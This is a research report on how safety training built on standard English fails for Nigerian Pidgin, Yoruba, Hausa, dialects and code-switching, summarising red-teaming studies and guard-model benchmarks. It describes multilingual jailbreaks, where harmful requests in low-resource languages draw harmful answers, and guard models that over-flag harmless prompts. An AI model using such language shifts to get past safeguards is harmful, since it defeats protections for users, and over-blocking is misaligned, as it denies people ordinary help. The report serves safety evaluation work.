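# Dialect and code-switching as a failure mode of safety training built on standard English

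## Safety training in standard English and the varieties it leaves out

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and to answer the rest. Most of the material for this safety training is in standard English, the edited written English of American and British schools and publishing. But people also write to these chatbots in African American English, Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa or Yoruba, and they often mix two languages in one sentence.

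*All Languages Matter* (2023), an early comparison of four widely used models, found that safety training in English carried over to other languages only in part, so those languages still needed safety work of their own. A model may refuse a harmful request, give a harmful answer, or fail to understand and give a non-answer, which is an incoherent or off-topic reply. A test that counts only harmful answers scores a non-answer the same as a refusal, even though the developer wanted a refusal.

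### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it some command of dozens of languages but no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers train that habit afterwards, in stages.

Developers usually begin safety training with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts together with the answers they want, such as a recipe when the prompt asks for one and a short refusal when it asks for a poison. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each desired answer more probable after its prompt, by minimising the sum of −log p(R | P) over all pairs of a prompt P and an answer R. Standard English enters the data through both the prompts and the answers. If every refusal in the data follows a prompt in edited English, the model may learn to react to the request, to the wording, or to both, because the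 formula does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Preference tuning comes next. Human annotators compare several answers to the same prompt. In the procedure that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, they gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to that prompt. Such comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a score to any answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, give the usual formula. For a prompt I with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, the reward model R minimises

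loss = −log σ( R(I, r⁺) − R(I, r⁻) )

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred answer brings it down to 0.13. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and further training raises the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point.

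At this stage the annotators matter as well as the prompts, because their preferences become the training target. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example, includes a voluntary survey of its annotators. The 21 who replied came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. They judged summaries, and the survey is six years old, so it is weak evidence about who labels safety data now. It still shows how a narrow group can set the standard without anyone intending it. Reward models can also give lower scores to African American English, a bias a later section examines.

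*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three open models favoured the safe answer in a pair over the unsafe one, which is one way to see how far the effects of preference tuning extend. The test used 100 English safety examples and machine translations of them. The margin between the safe and unsafe answers was clearly smaller in lower-resource languages, which have less digital text for training. The margin was also related, to some extent, to how often the models gave harmful answers.

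Shen and colleagues tested one possible remedy, translating the training data into more languages, on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They compared five high-resource languages, including English, with five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo, and measured the share of relevant replies that were harmful. Before any safety training, the shares were 77.4% in the high-resource group and 80.4% in the low-resource group. In Meta's own safety-tuned version they were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the training reduced harmful replies in both groups but widened the gap from 3 points to 21. The researchers' own fine-tuning on translated data gave 57.4% and 70.6%, and their preference tuning with a multilingual reward model gave 66.0% and 78.0%. They concluded that the bottleneck is pre-training, because safety data in Igbo has little to build on in a model trained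 on little Igbo text. The experiment used a small model and relied on machine translation throughout, and poor translations could account for some of the shortfall.

Developers often add guard models to a finished model. These are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model needs a list of harm categories with examples of each, and these lists mostly follow Western law and policy, so they can miss harms specific to a place. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in Hausa in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. A list that an American company writes for American users is unlikely to mention those products.

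The same review describes guard models for particular regions. SEALGuard, built for Southeast Asian languages, improved on the defence success rate of Meta's LlamaGuard by 48%. Its developers trained it on their own collection of local and translated prompts, which probably gave it some advantage. English-language classifiers can also be useful for other languages. In another study in the review, translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. This approach depends on a translator that can handle the variety in question.

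Finally, developers and outside researchers test the trained model, and their tests also favor English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, identifies the lack of non-English datasets as the most apparent gap in the field. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of the research, covering nearly 300 publications. For 2024 it counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 others, so roughly three in four dealt only with English. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of text and speakers. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they study, so readers have to infer that a finding about "language models" is a finding about English. The survey also found that few developers report any multilingual safety training. These figures measure how much attention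 researchers and developers give each language, not how safe models are in it, and they cannot show how much of the English was standard English.

Most test sets in other languages are translations of English ones. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, translation can change what a prompt means and mislead the people who label it. A translated test also covers the same harms as the English original, so it can miss the Hausa case above, as the original would.

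### Dialect, creole, code-switching and low-resource language

Research on this subject often puts everything other than standard English under one label, even though each kind of text gives a model a different problem.

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. In African American English, for example, *I'ma* ("I'm going to") follows rules just as the standard form does. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) took one harmless instruction, a request for a short one-sentence response, and rewrote it in African American English and in Singlish. The Singlish version opens with "Eh, I need help with this leh" and puts *can* at the end to make a question. They drafted these versions with the help of a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but did not recruit native speakers. They say the results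 show how models respond to markers of dialect, not to fully natural speech.

A creole is a full language that grew out of contact between several languages. Nigerian Pidgin, also called Naija, is an English-based creole spoken across Nigeria. Code-switching, or code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages or varieties in one conversation or sentence. An invented request shows the difference:

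| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| Standard English | Please, how do I cook rice for ten people? |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Abeg, how I go take cook rice for ten people? |
| English–Yoruba code-switching | Ẹ jọ̀ọ́, how do I cook rice fún ènìyàn mẹ́wàá? |

Nearly every word in the Pidgin line looks English, but the line has its own grammar. *Go* marks the future, and *take* is part of asking how. A model could treat the line as faulty English and still guess the meaning. The third line has English grammar in the middle and Yoruba at both ends, so a model needs both languages to understand the whole request. Pidgin use and code-switching overlap in practice. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, call Nigerian Pidgin a creole and also stress how much its speakers switch into English. But a sentence wholly in Pidgin is in one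 language, so a test of Pidgin does not necessarily test code-switching.

A language is "low-resource" when little data is available in it, whatever its structure or number of speakers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages have a share above 1%, medium-resource languages have between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages have less than 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this measure, although the paper lists it as having 285 million native speakers. Nigerian Pidgin is both a creole and low-resource. African American English is harder to place on such a scale because an archive sorted by language counts it as English, which has the most data.

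### Measuring refusal, harm and comprehension

Anyanwu and colleagues define measures that cover most of what studies in this field report. This report uses plainer names for some of them.

| Measure | Formula | Name in their study |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | refused prompts ÷ all prompts | refusal rate |
| Harmful-answer rate | harmful answers ÷ all harmful prompts | attack success rate |
| Harmful share of answered prompts | harmful answers ÷ (all prompts − refused prompts) | harmful content rate |
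| Comprehension rate | prompts understood ÷ all prompts | comprehension rate |
| Safety gap | harmful-answer rate in the variety − harmful-answer rate in standard English | cross-lingual safety gap |

A high refusal rate is good only if the prompts are harmful, since on harmless prompts it measures over-refusal. The third measure counts any reply that isn't a refusal as an answer, so nonsense replies enlarge its denominator. A positive safety gap means that the model gives harmful answers more often in the variety than in standard English. A negative gap can mean that the model is safer in the variety, or that it did not interpret the prompts correctly.

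Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful prompts in standard English and the same 100 in another variety. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity, every refusal counts as a sign that the model understood the prompt.

| | Standard English | Other variety |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 4 |
| Harmful answers | 16 | 8 |
| Non-answers | 4 | 88 |
| Comprehension rate | 96% | 12% |
| Harmful-answer rate | 16% | 8% |
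| Harmful share of answered prompts | 80% | 8% |
| Harmful share of understood prompts | 17% | 67% |

The model looks twice as safe in the other variety when judged by its harmful-answer rate, with a safety gap of minus 8 points. It looks ten times as safe when judged by the harmful share of answered prompts, because the denominator includes 88 non-answers. Yet it gave harmful answers to 8 of the 12 prompts it understood. If a later version understood 96 prompts and still gave harmful answers to two thirds of them, the count would rise from 8 to 64 solely because its language skills had improved. Anyanwu and colleagues found that several models appeared safe in Yoruba because their comprehension was low, so they recommend reporting comprehension next to any measure of refusal or harm.

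Anyanwu and colleagues had two native speakers of each language sort the replies. Many studies instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, often after machine translation into English. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings closely matched those of human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They checked only translated replies to 15 prompts in 30 languages, so the result does not establish how well a judge handles dialect or mixed text.

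Keyword searches for phrases like "I cannot" take less work but are less precise. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals were outright policy refusals. The rest were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Both leave the user without help, but the difference matters when judging whether safety training was at work.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises a related objection to existing multilingual tests. They measure safety only by whether a model refuses, so they miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous premise without objecting. In languages that a model handles badly, the tests can also count broken grammar as evidence about safety.

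The first findings on GPT-4, long since replaced by newer models, date from 2023 and 2024. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that its safeguards were much less effective in low-resource languages than in English. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts and found unsafe replies to about 1% of them in English and 10% in three low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues found harmful rates of 25% to 38% in nine low-resource languages, compared with 2% or less in nine high-resource ones.

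The last two sets of figures use different denominators. Deng and colleagues divided by all replies, while Shen and colleagues divided only by the relevant ones. For GPT-4, this choice changes the size of the gap between Hausa and Chinese but not its direction. In Hausa, 76% of its replies were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all prompts got a relevant, harmful reply. In Chinese, the rate was zero by either method.

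For the safety-tuned Llama 2, the choice of measure reverses the result. Only 36.8% of its replies in low-resource languages were relevant, against 90.8% in high-resource ones. Multiplying these averages by the harmful rates of 57.0% and 35.6% gives harmful answers to roughly 21% of all prompts in low-resource languages and 32% in high-resource ones. By the harmful-answer rate, the model comes out safer in languages like Hausa and Igbo, where it had seemed much less safe, because it so often failed to give a relevant reply in them.

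## Six models tested in Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba

Anyanwu and colleagues tested six models in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, and scored the same replies for refusal, harm and comprehension. The Pidgin results are better evidence about safety training than the Yoruba ones, because every model understood at least half of the Pidgin prompts, while two models understood fewer than one in ten of the Yoruba prompts. Two of the six models gave harmful answers clearly more often in Pidgin than in English, and refusals lost in Pidgin explain only a small part of that increase. Across all six models, nearly all of the increase came from one kind of harm.

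### How the researchers built the test

The researchers began with 400 harmful prompts in English, 100 in each of four categories: hate and abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 of these from four published English test sets, replacing generic references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and locally available materials. They wrote the other 228 to cover harms that the English sets leave out, such as false political claims on WhatsApp and stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic groups. Political manipulation had the most new prompts, 67 out of 100.

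Every prompt states its harmful aim openly in a single message, without role-play or earlier conversation. Such requests should be the easiest for a model to recognise as harmful. The set contains no harmless prompts, so the study cannot measure over-refusal.

A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin from scratch, because Pidgin has no standard spelling and machine translation handles it badly. The researchers had few qualified people for Yoruba, so they used Google Translate to produce a draft and had a native Yoruba linguist correct it. They told all translators to keep the harmful intent and not to soften any prompt. A corrected machine draft may still read less naturally than a fresh translation, which could explain some of the difference in comprehension between Yoruba and Pidgin.

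Two of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, come from Meta, which trained them mainly on English. They allow a comparison between a small and a large model from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B covers more than 100 languages. Cohere's Aya 101 covers 101 languages, including Yoruba, and about half of them are low-resource. The other two, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, are commercial models. The researchers ran all six at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so that others could reproduce the replies.

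A keyword search flagged likely refusals, and human evaluators then confirmed them. Two native speakers of each language judged, yes or no, whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. A reply counted as helpful if it dealt with the substance of the request, harmful or not, and a refusal was supposed to score zero. The test for harm depended on the category. A reply to a request for harmful instructions counted as harmful if it gave steps that someone could act on. The bar was much lower for replies about cultural stereotypes, which counted as harmful if they promoted a negative or an overly positive generalisation about a Nigerian group.

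The annotators agreed well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.64 to 1.00, above the researchers' preset minimum of 0.60. A third person settled the 341 disagreements. The perfect agreement on refusals is weak evidence of reliability because the keyword search had already marked them. A more serious limit is that each language had its own pair of annotators, so the English and Pidgin pairs may have judged harm by different standards even though the members of each pair agreed with each other.

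Six models each answered 1,200 prompts, producing 7,200 replies. The published rates come from a 30% sample of 2,160 replies, balanced across models, languages and harm categories. Each model has 120 scored replies in each language.

### Refusals and harmful answers in Pidgin

The table gives each rate as a percentage of all prompts, in the order English / Pidgin / Yoruba.

| Model | Refusal rate | Harmful-answer rate | Comprehension rate |
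|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 67 / 55 | 13 / 12 / 6 | 98 / 98 / 92 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 37 / 1 | 18 / 23 / 41 | 50 / 55 / 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 36 / 0 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 68 / 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 27 / 1 | 13 / 28 / 1 | 99 / 87 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 8 / 0 | 34 / 46 / 11 | 82 / 50 / 8 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 60 / 48 / 25 | 68 / 52 / 28 |

Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts, the highest rate of any model, and 55% of the Yoruba prompts. Three other models refused none of the Yoruba prompts, and had refused 38%, 21% and 5% of the English ones. In their abstract, Anyanwu and colleagues write that models which rejected up to 69% of prompts in English rejected as few as 0% in Yoruba, and they attribute this to a failure to understand, but the two percentages come from different models.

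GPT-4o Mini had the largest real fall in refusal rate, from 47% to 1% in Yoruba, and poor comprehension does not explain it well. According to the annotators, the model understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to 41% of all the Yoruba prompts. This is the clearest failure of safety training in the study. Qwen3 32B also refused 1% in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts and gave almost no harmful answers. Its low comprehension made it look safe, and *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that safety is overestimated in the same way for African languages more widely.

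The rate of harmful answers rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba. The abstract also reports that harmful answers increased for most models in the Nigerian languages, which is true only for Pidgin.

Refusal rates in Pidgin stayed much closer to the English level, falling by 1 to 13 points depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o Mini had the largest drops. If safety training had tied refusal to the exact wording of standard English, Pidgin's different grammar and spelling should have lowered the rates more. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, which probably helps.

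But a steady refusal rate did not keep harmful answers down. Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of the prompts in English and 36% in Pidgin, yet its harmful-answer rate nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%. A short calculation separates the effect of refusing less from the effect of answering differently. The harmful-answer rate is the product of two shares:

harmful-answer rate = (1 − refusal rate) × harmful share of answered prompts

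For Llama 3.3 70B, this is 62% × 26% = 16% in English and 64% × 48% = 31% in Pidgin. If only the refusal rate had changed, the Pidgin figure would have been 64% × 26%, or about 17%. Fewer refusals therefore account for roughly 1 point of the 15-point increase. The other 14 come from prompts that the model answered in both languages, but more harmfully in Pidgin.

The next table repeats the calculation for each model. It also gives a 95% interval for each safety gap, which reflects the small number of scored replies. With harmful-answer rates p₁ in English and p₂ in Pidgin, and 120 replies behind each, the interval is

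(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/120 + p₂(1 − p₂)/120 )

| Model | Safety gap in Pidgin (points) | 95% interval | Change expected from fewer refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +15 | 4 to 26 | +1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +15 | 5 to 25 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12 | 0 to 24 | +6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +5 | −5 to 15 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1 | −9 to 7 | +1 |
| Aya 101 | −12 | −25 to 1 | +1 |

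Only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B have gaps clearly above zero, and both would pass a stricter test that corrects for six comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B is borderline. GPT-4o Mini's 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but its 23-point gap in Yoruba could not. Aya 101 gave fewer harmful answers in Pidgin than in English, but it also understood fewer prompts, and its harmful-answer rate of 48% was still the highest of the six. The intervals are calculated as if the English and Pidgin replies were separate samples, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller if the researchers scored the same prompts in both languages.

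In the two clear cases, refusals mostly carried over to Pidgin, but the remaining answers got worse. In English, Qwen3 32B refused 34% of the prompts and, based on its helpfulness scores, dealt with the substance of another 34%. It did neither for the other 32%, although the annotators judged that it had understood 99% of the prompts. Many of those replies were probably evasions, such as a general warning or a change of subject. In Pidgin, the share of replies that did neither fell to 4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 26% to 14%. Safety training may have taught both models to evade harmful requests as well as refuse them, and the evasion may have carried over to Pidgin less well than the refusals did. This is an inference from published averages, and the helpfulness scores it depends on have problems of their own.

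### Which harms became more common

The rise in Pidgin also came mostly from prompts about cultural stereotypes, where the share of harmful answers across all six models went from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. Each figure is based on 180 replies, and the interval for the increase is about 8 to 28 percentage points. In the other three categories combined, the rate was 26% in English and 27% in Pidgin.

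The models refused 52% of prompts seeking harmful instructions and gave harmful answers to 27%, with the same rates in both languages. Harmful answers to hate and abuse prompts rose from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. For political manipulation prompts, refusals fell from 40% to 32%, but harmful answers also fell slightly, from 29% to 27%.

Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safety filters are worse at recognising cultural and social harms, particularly in Pidgin, and the figures are consistent with this. A request for dangerous instructions often contains a word that marks it as harmful, usually the same word in Pidgin as in English, but a request to explain why one ethnic group is less intelligent than another may contain no such word, so a model has to interpret the whole sentence.

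The scoring could also have contributed. Deciding whether a sentence promotes a generalisation about a group takes far more judgement than deciding whether a reply lists usable steps, so a difference in strictness between the English and Pidgin annotators would matter most in this category. Having bilingual annotators score a mixed batch of English and Pidgin replies to the same stereotype prompts would show how much of the 18 points is due to the models. The published category figures also pool the six models, so they do not show whether stereotypes account for the gaps of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

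### Inconsistencies in the scores

Several figures in the study are hard to reconcile with its scoring rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English prompts. A refusal should score zero for helpfulness, so its helpfulness rate in English should be at most 31%. The reported rate is 48%, which means at least 17 of every 100 replies must have counted as both refused and helpful. The annotators may have given credit to refusals that explained the problem or offered a harmless alternative. Gemini's scores in Pidgin and Yoruba are consistent with the rule, so the drop in its helpfulness from 48% in English to 29% in Pidgin may come from the scoring rather than the model.

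The comprehension rate has a similar problem. GPT-4o Mini scores 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba. English is its strongest language, so better understanding of Yoruba is very unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely cause is how the annotators scored refusals. GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of the English prompts and answered 53%, so 50% is about what it would score if hardly any of its refusals counted as understanding. Gemini refused 69% and scored 98%, so nearly all of its refusals must have counted. The same is true of Qwen3 32B. The annotators may have counted refusals that named what was wrong with the request but not bare apologies, which show less understanding. If so, GPT-4o Mini's comprehension rate rose in Yoruba because the model had stopped refusing.

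For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, the harmful-answer rate (11%) is higher than the comprehension rate (8%), so some harmful replies were to prompts the model had not understood. The researchers noticed that this model sometimes repeated the Yoruba prompt word for word. If the prompt contained an insult or stereotype, the reply would contain it too, which may be why some of these replies were counted as harmful.

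This doesn't change the refusal or harmful-answer rates, but it weakens conclusions based on comparing comprehension between models. Anyanwu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.76 between comprehension and harmful answers in Pidgin, and they take it to mean that models with better Pidgin gave fewer harmful answers. The correlation is based on six data points, and the scoring itself produces part of it, because for Gemini and Qwen3 each refusal raises the comprehension rate and rules out a harmful answer.

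*That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside check on comprehension for two of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Mini. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless factual questions in standard English and in West African Pidgin. Gemini's error rate was 45% in English and 53% in Pidgin, and GPT-4o Mini's was 54% and 64%. The English rates are high partly because the questions came from a reading test and the researchers left out the passages that contain the answers. They report that the increase was statistically significant for GPT-4o Mini but not for Gemini. Their p-values look like those of a test that treats the English rate as exact. When sampling error in both the English and Pidgin rates is included, even GPT-4o Mini's 10-point increase could be chance.

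On this evidence, both models understand Pidgin somewhat less well than English, and there is no sign that GPT-4o Mini fails on half of its English prompts because it doesn't understand them. Coggins and colleagues also observed that the models rarely indicated that they had not understood a question. In one case, a model treated the West African exclamation "Chai" as a scientist's name and answered accordingly. A comprehension score based on whether the reply is coherent and on topic could miss such a misreading.

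### Broadcast Pidgin and everyday Naija

Results for "Pidgin" also depend on which Pidgin the prompts are in. Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024), in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, compared two written forms that Nigerians use. One is West African Pidgin English as it appears on the BBC's Pidgin news site, which the broadcaster launched in 2017 for readers in several countries. The other is Naija as volunteers write it on Wikipedia, which has accepted it as a language of its own since 2022. Speakers of one can understand the other, but the two look quite different on the page:

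| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | Two persons in the car were injured. |
| Broadcast West African Pidgin | Two pesin in di car dey injured. |
| Wikipedia Naija | Na wund di two pesin get for di moto. |

The broadcast sentence keeps the English word order and most of the English words, while the Naija sentence rearranges the whole statement and uses *moto* for "car". According to Adelani and colleagues, educated Nigerians who also read English tend to favour the broadcast form, but Naija is the language of everyday life. The web has about 160,000 sentences in the broadcast form and 25,000 in Naija.

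To see which form the models had learned, the researchers took 500 sentences from Naija Wikipedia, had a bilingual speaker translate them into English, and had a professional translator put the English into the BBC's style. They then asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to translate in both directions and scored the results with ChrF++, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of letters and words two texts share.

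Translating from English without any examples, GPT-4o scored 75 for broadcast Pidgin and 52 for Naija. Adding five sample translations to the prompt raised the broadcast Pidgin score by 8 points and the Naija score by 3. Adelani and colleagues conclude that generative AI works only with the broadcast form and that it is hard to teach a model Naija with a few examples. In one sentence they examined closely, however, GPT-4o produced almost accurate Naija after five examples, and they take this as a sign that it can learn from them.

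By their own measurements, the untranslated English sentences already score 73 against the broadcast version and 51 against the Naija version. Much of the difference between 75 and 52 therefore reflects how close broadcast Pidgin is to English, regardless of what the model has learned. In both cases, GPT-4o's first attempt was barely better than returning the English unchanged. Naija's unsettled spelling also lowers the scores, because a correct translation that has *suppose* where the reference has *sopos* counts as partly wrong.

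When translating into English, GPT-4o scored 84 from broadcast Pidgin and 69 from Naija, about 10 and 18 points higher than the untranslated text scored. The model still understood Naija less well, but it could clearly read a good deal of Naija that it could not write. This matters for refusals because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it. The test covers one task and 500 sentences, none of them harmful requests, so it gives no direct evidence about safety.

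A dataset's label does not reliably show which form of Pidgin the dataset contains. Adelani and colleagues also trained a smaller translation model on Nigerian newspaper articles written in what the dataset's makers call Naija, and the model scored 80 on broadcast Pidgin but 52 on Wikipedia Naija, which suggests the articles were closer to broadcast Pidgin. A developer who adds a "Nigerian Pidgin" dataset to safety training could therefore be adding mostly broadcast Pidgin without knowing it.

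The same uncertainty applies to the test by Anyanwu and colleagues. A native speaker wrote the Pidgin prompts, which is a better start than machine translation, but the study gives no spelling convention and doesn't specify where the prompts fall between the two forms. If they lean towards English spelling and word order, the refusal rates may overstate how often the models refuse prompts from people who write Pidgin the way they speak it.

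Two volunteer editors told Adelani and colleagues that Naija Wikipedia consists largely of biographies of notable Nigerians, such as musicians and actors, and that contributors may write about sensitive subjects like health only by directly translating an existing article. A model that learns Naija from these pages is exposed to little Naija text on subjects where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

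Developers could collect more everyday Pidgin from social media. But if Pidgin is more common in hateful Nigerian posts than in harmless ones, a guard model trained on those posts may learn to treat Pidgin spelling as a sign of hate. It would then block harmless Pidgin messages and could still miss a stereotype in polite standard English. This is an inference from how classifiers learn, and testing it would require harmless Pidgin prompts, which the six-model study did not include.

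### Expert-written prompts and newer models

Test queries can also be written in Pidgin from the start rather than translated into it. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda collected 8,091 queries from 155 professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The contributors included physicians, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders, and 37 of them were from Nigeria, the most from any country. The team first trained them, in workshops and through an Android app, to write queries likely to draw an unsafe answer from a chatbot. The app rejected near-duplicates, the professionals labelled each query by topic and by the social group it concerned, and team members who knew the language and region then checked the results.

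More than 60% of the queries are in English, and the rest are in six African languages, including Nigerian Pidgin. The subjects differ by language in a way that a translated test set would not reproduce. The English queries mostly concern formal fields such as health, education and law, while over 60% of those in African languages concern health, work, or culture and religion.

The queries are also less blunt than those in the six-model study. They average 58 words, and many include a false or prejudiced belief in an ordinary question. One from Nigeria mentions the opinion that depression affects only women and asks whether men never suffer from it. A good answer would correct the belief rather than refuse the question, so a test built on these queries would have to score the content of the answers instead of relying on the refusal rate. Rashid and colleagues collected the data but did not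 test any models on it. They also had trouble recruiting experienced professionals, and the younger ones they recruited instead wrote slightly weaker queries.

The six models Anyanwu and colleagues tested are now well behind the most capable models, and there seems to be no comparable safety test of newer models in Pidgin. Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but in Hausa, and did not find that the models were simply less safe than in English.

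Recent work on Pidgin measures other abilities. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on facts about Nigeria in English and four Nigerian languages. The six frontier models scored closest to their English results in Pidgin and furthest below them in Yoruba. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each scored only two points lower in Pidgin than in English. The two small models adapted to Nigerian languages did far worse than the frontier models, so adaptation alone had not taught them the facts.

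Understanding tone may be harder. In a pilot for *Wazobia Eval* (2026), a test of emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning in Pidgin, GPT-5.5 named the right emotion in 7 of 16 examples. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be from about 23% to 67%. A weakness in understanding tone would matter for safety because insults and stereotypes often depend on it.

Understanding Pidgin well removes one cause of harmful answers, but it does not guarantee a refusal. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts, yet its harmful-answer rate still more than doubled. The newer models may have better safety training as well as better Pidgin, but confirming this would require a direct test.

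A software developer in Nigeria has proposed a test that would pay native speakers to rewrite more than 100 harmful standard English prompts in natural Pidgin and in mixed language. Every version would then go to current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The proposal has no results yet. With about 100 prompts in each version, a safety gap would have to reach roughly ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The developer also plans to record only whether a model refuses or complies, so the test would need separate scores for comprehension and for evasive replies. Evasive replies are where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B appear to have changed most.

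## Refusals and failed answers in African languages

Hausa, Amharic and Somali share far less vocabulary with English than Nigerian Pidgin does, so a model that has learned to refuse in English has fewer familiar words by which to identify a harmful request. Models usually refuse harmful requests less often in these languages than in English, but they mostly give non-answers instead, and harmful answers increase much less. The strongest recent models keep most of their safety behaviour, while small open models can lose nearly all of it.

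### Paired prompts in ten languages

The dataset *AfriGuard*, from October 2026, covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, but not Nigerian Pidgin. Every harmful prompt has harmless counterparts set in the same situation, so a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic alone. In one Swahili scenario, fraudsters pose as aid organisations in the Congolese city of Goma. An unsafe prompt asks for help with the fraud, and a safe one asks how to register a charity there legally.

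The researchers drew up ten harm categories from an English test set, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the advice of two specialists in African AI governance. xAI's Grok 3 then generated about 500 scenarios in English for each language, with two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario. The researchers chose Grok 3 partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects.

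Three native speakers per language rated the scenarios for plausibility and cultural authenticity, with 3 out of 5 enough for approval. They approved at least 98% in nine of the languages but only about 85% in Wolof. Native speakers also corrected the Google Translate drafts and labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe. Agreement on the labels was almost perfect (average kappa 0.985), although the researchers had asked teams with low agreement to review their labels.

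Grok 3's instructions were to base safe prompts on a mild version of each scenario and unsafe prompts on an extreme version, which made the two kinds easy to tell apart. The dataset therefore contains few borderline prompts, and a guard model that does badly on it would probably do worse on subtler requests.

### Missed harm and over-flagging

A guard model can miss harm by labeling an unsafe prompt as safe, which lets a dangerous request through to the chatbot. It can also over-flag by labeling a safe prompt as unsafe, which blocks someone with an ordinary question.

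The F1 score combines both errors in one number. For unsafe prompts, precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The *AfriGuard* researchers calculated F1 separately for unsafe and safe prompts, then averaged the two scores, weighting each by its number of prompts. The hypothetical guard models below each label 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts.

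| Guard model | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 | 0 | 67% |
| Strict | 0 | 300 | 67% |
| Coin toss | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 0 | 500 | 33% |

The lenient and strict models have the same score, although one lets most harmful requests through and the other blocks most harmless ones.

In the African languages, nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less, barely better than chance. Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others, including Google's ShieldGemma, tended to flag too much. A developer who put Llama Guard in front of a Hausa chatbot would get little protection, and one who chose ShieldGemma would turn away many users with harmless questions. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma outscored the 27-billion-parameter version, so a larger model was not necessarily better.

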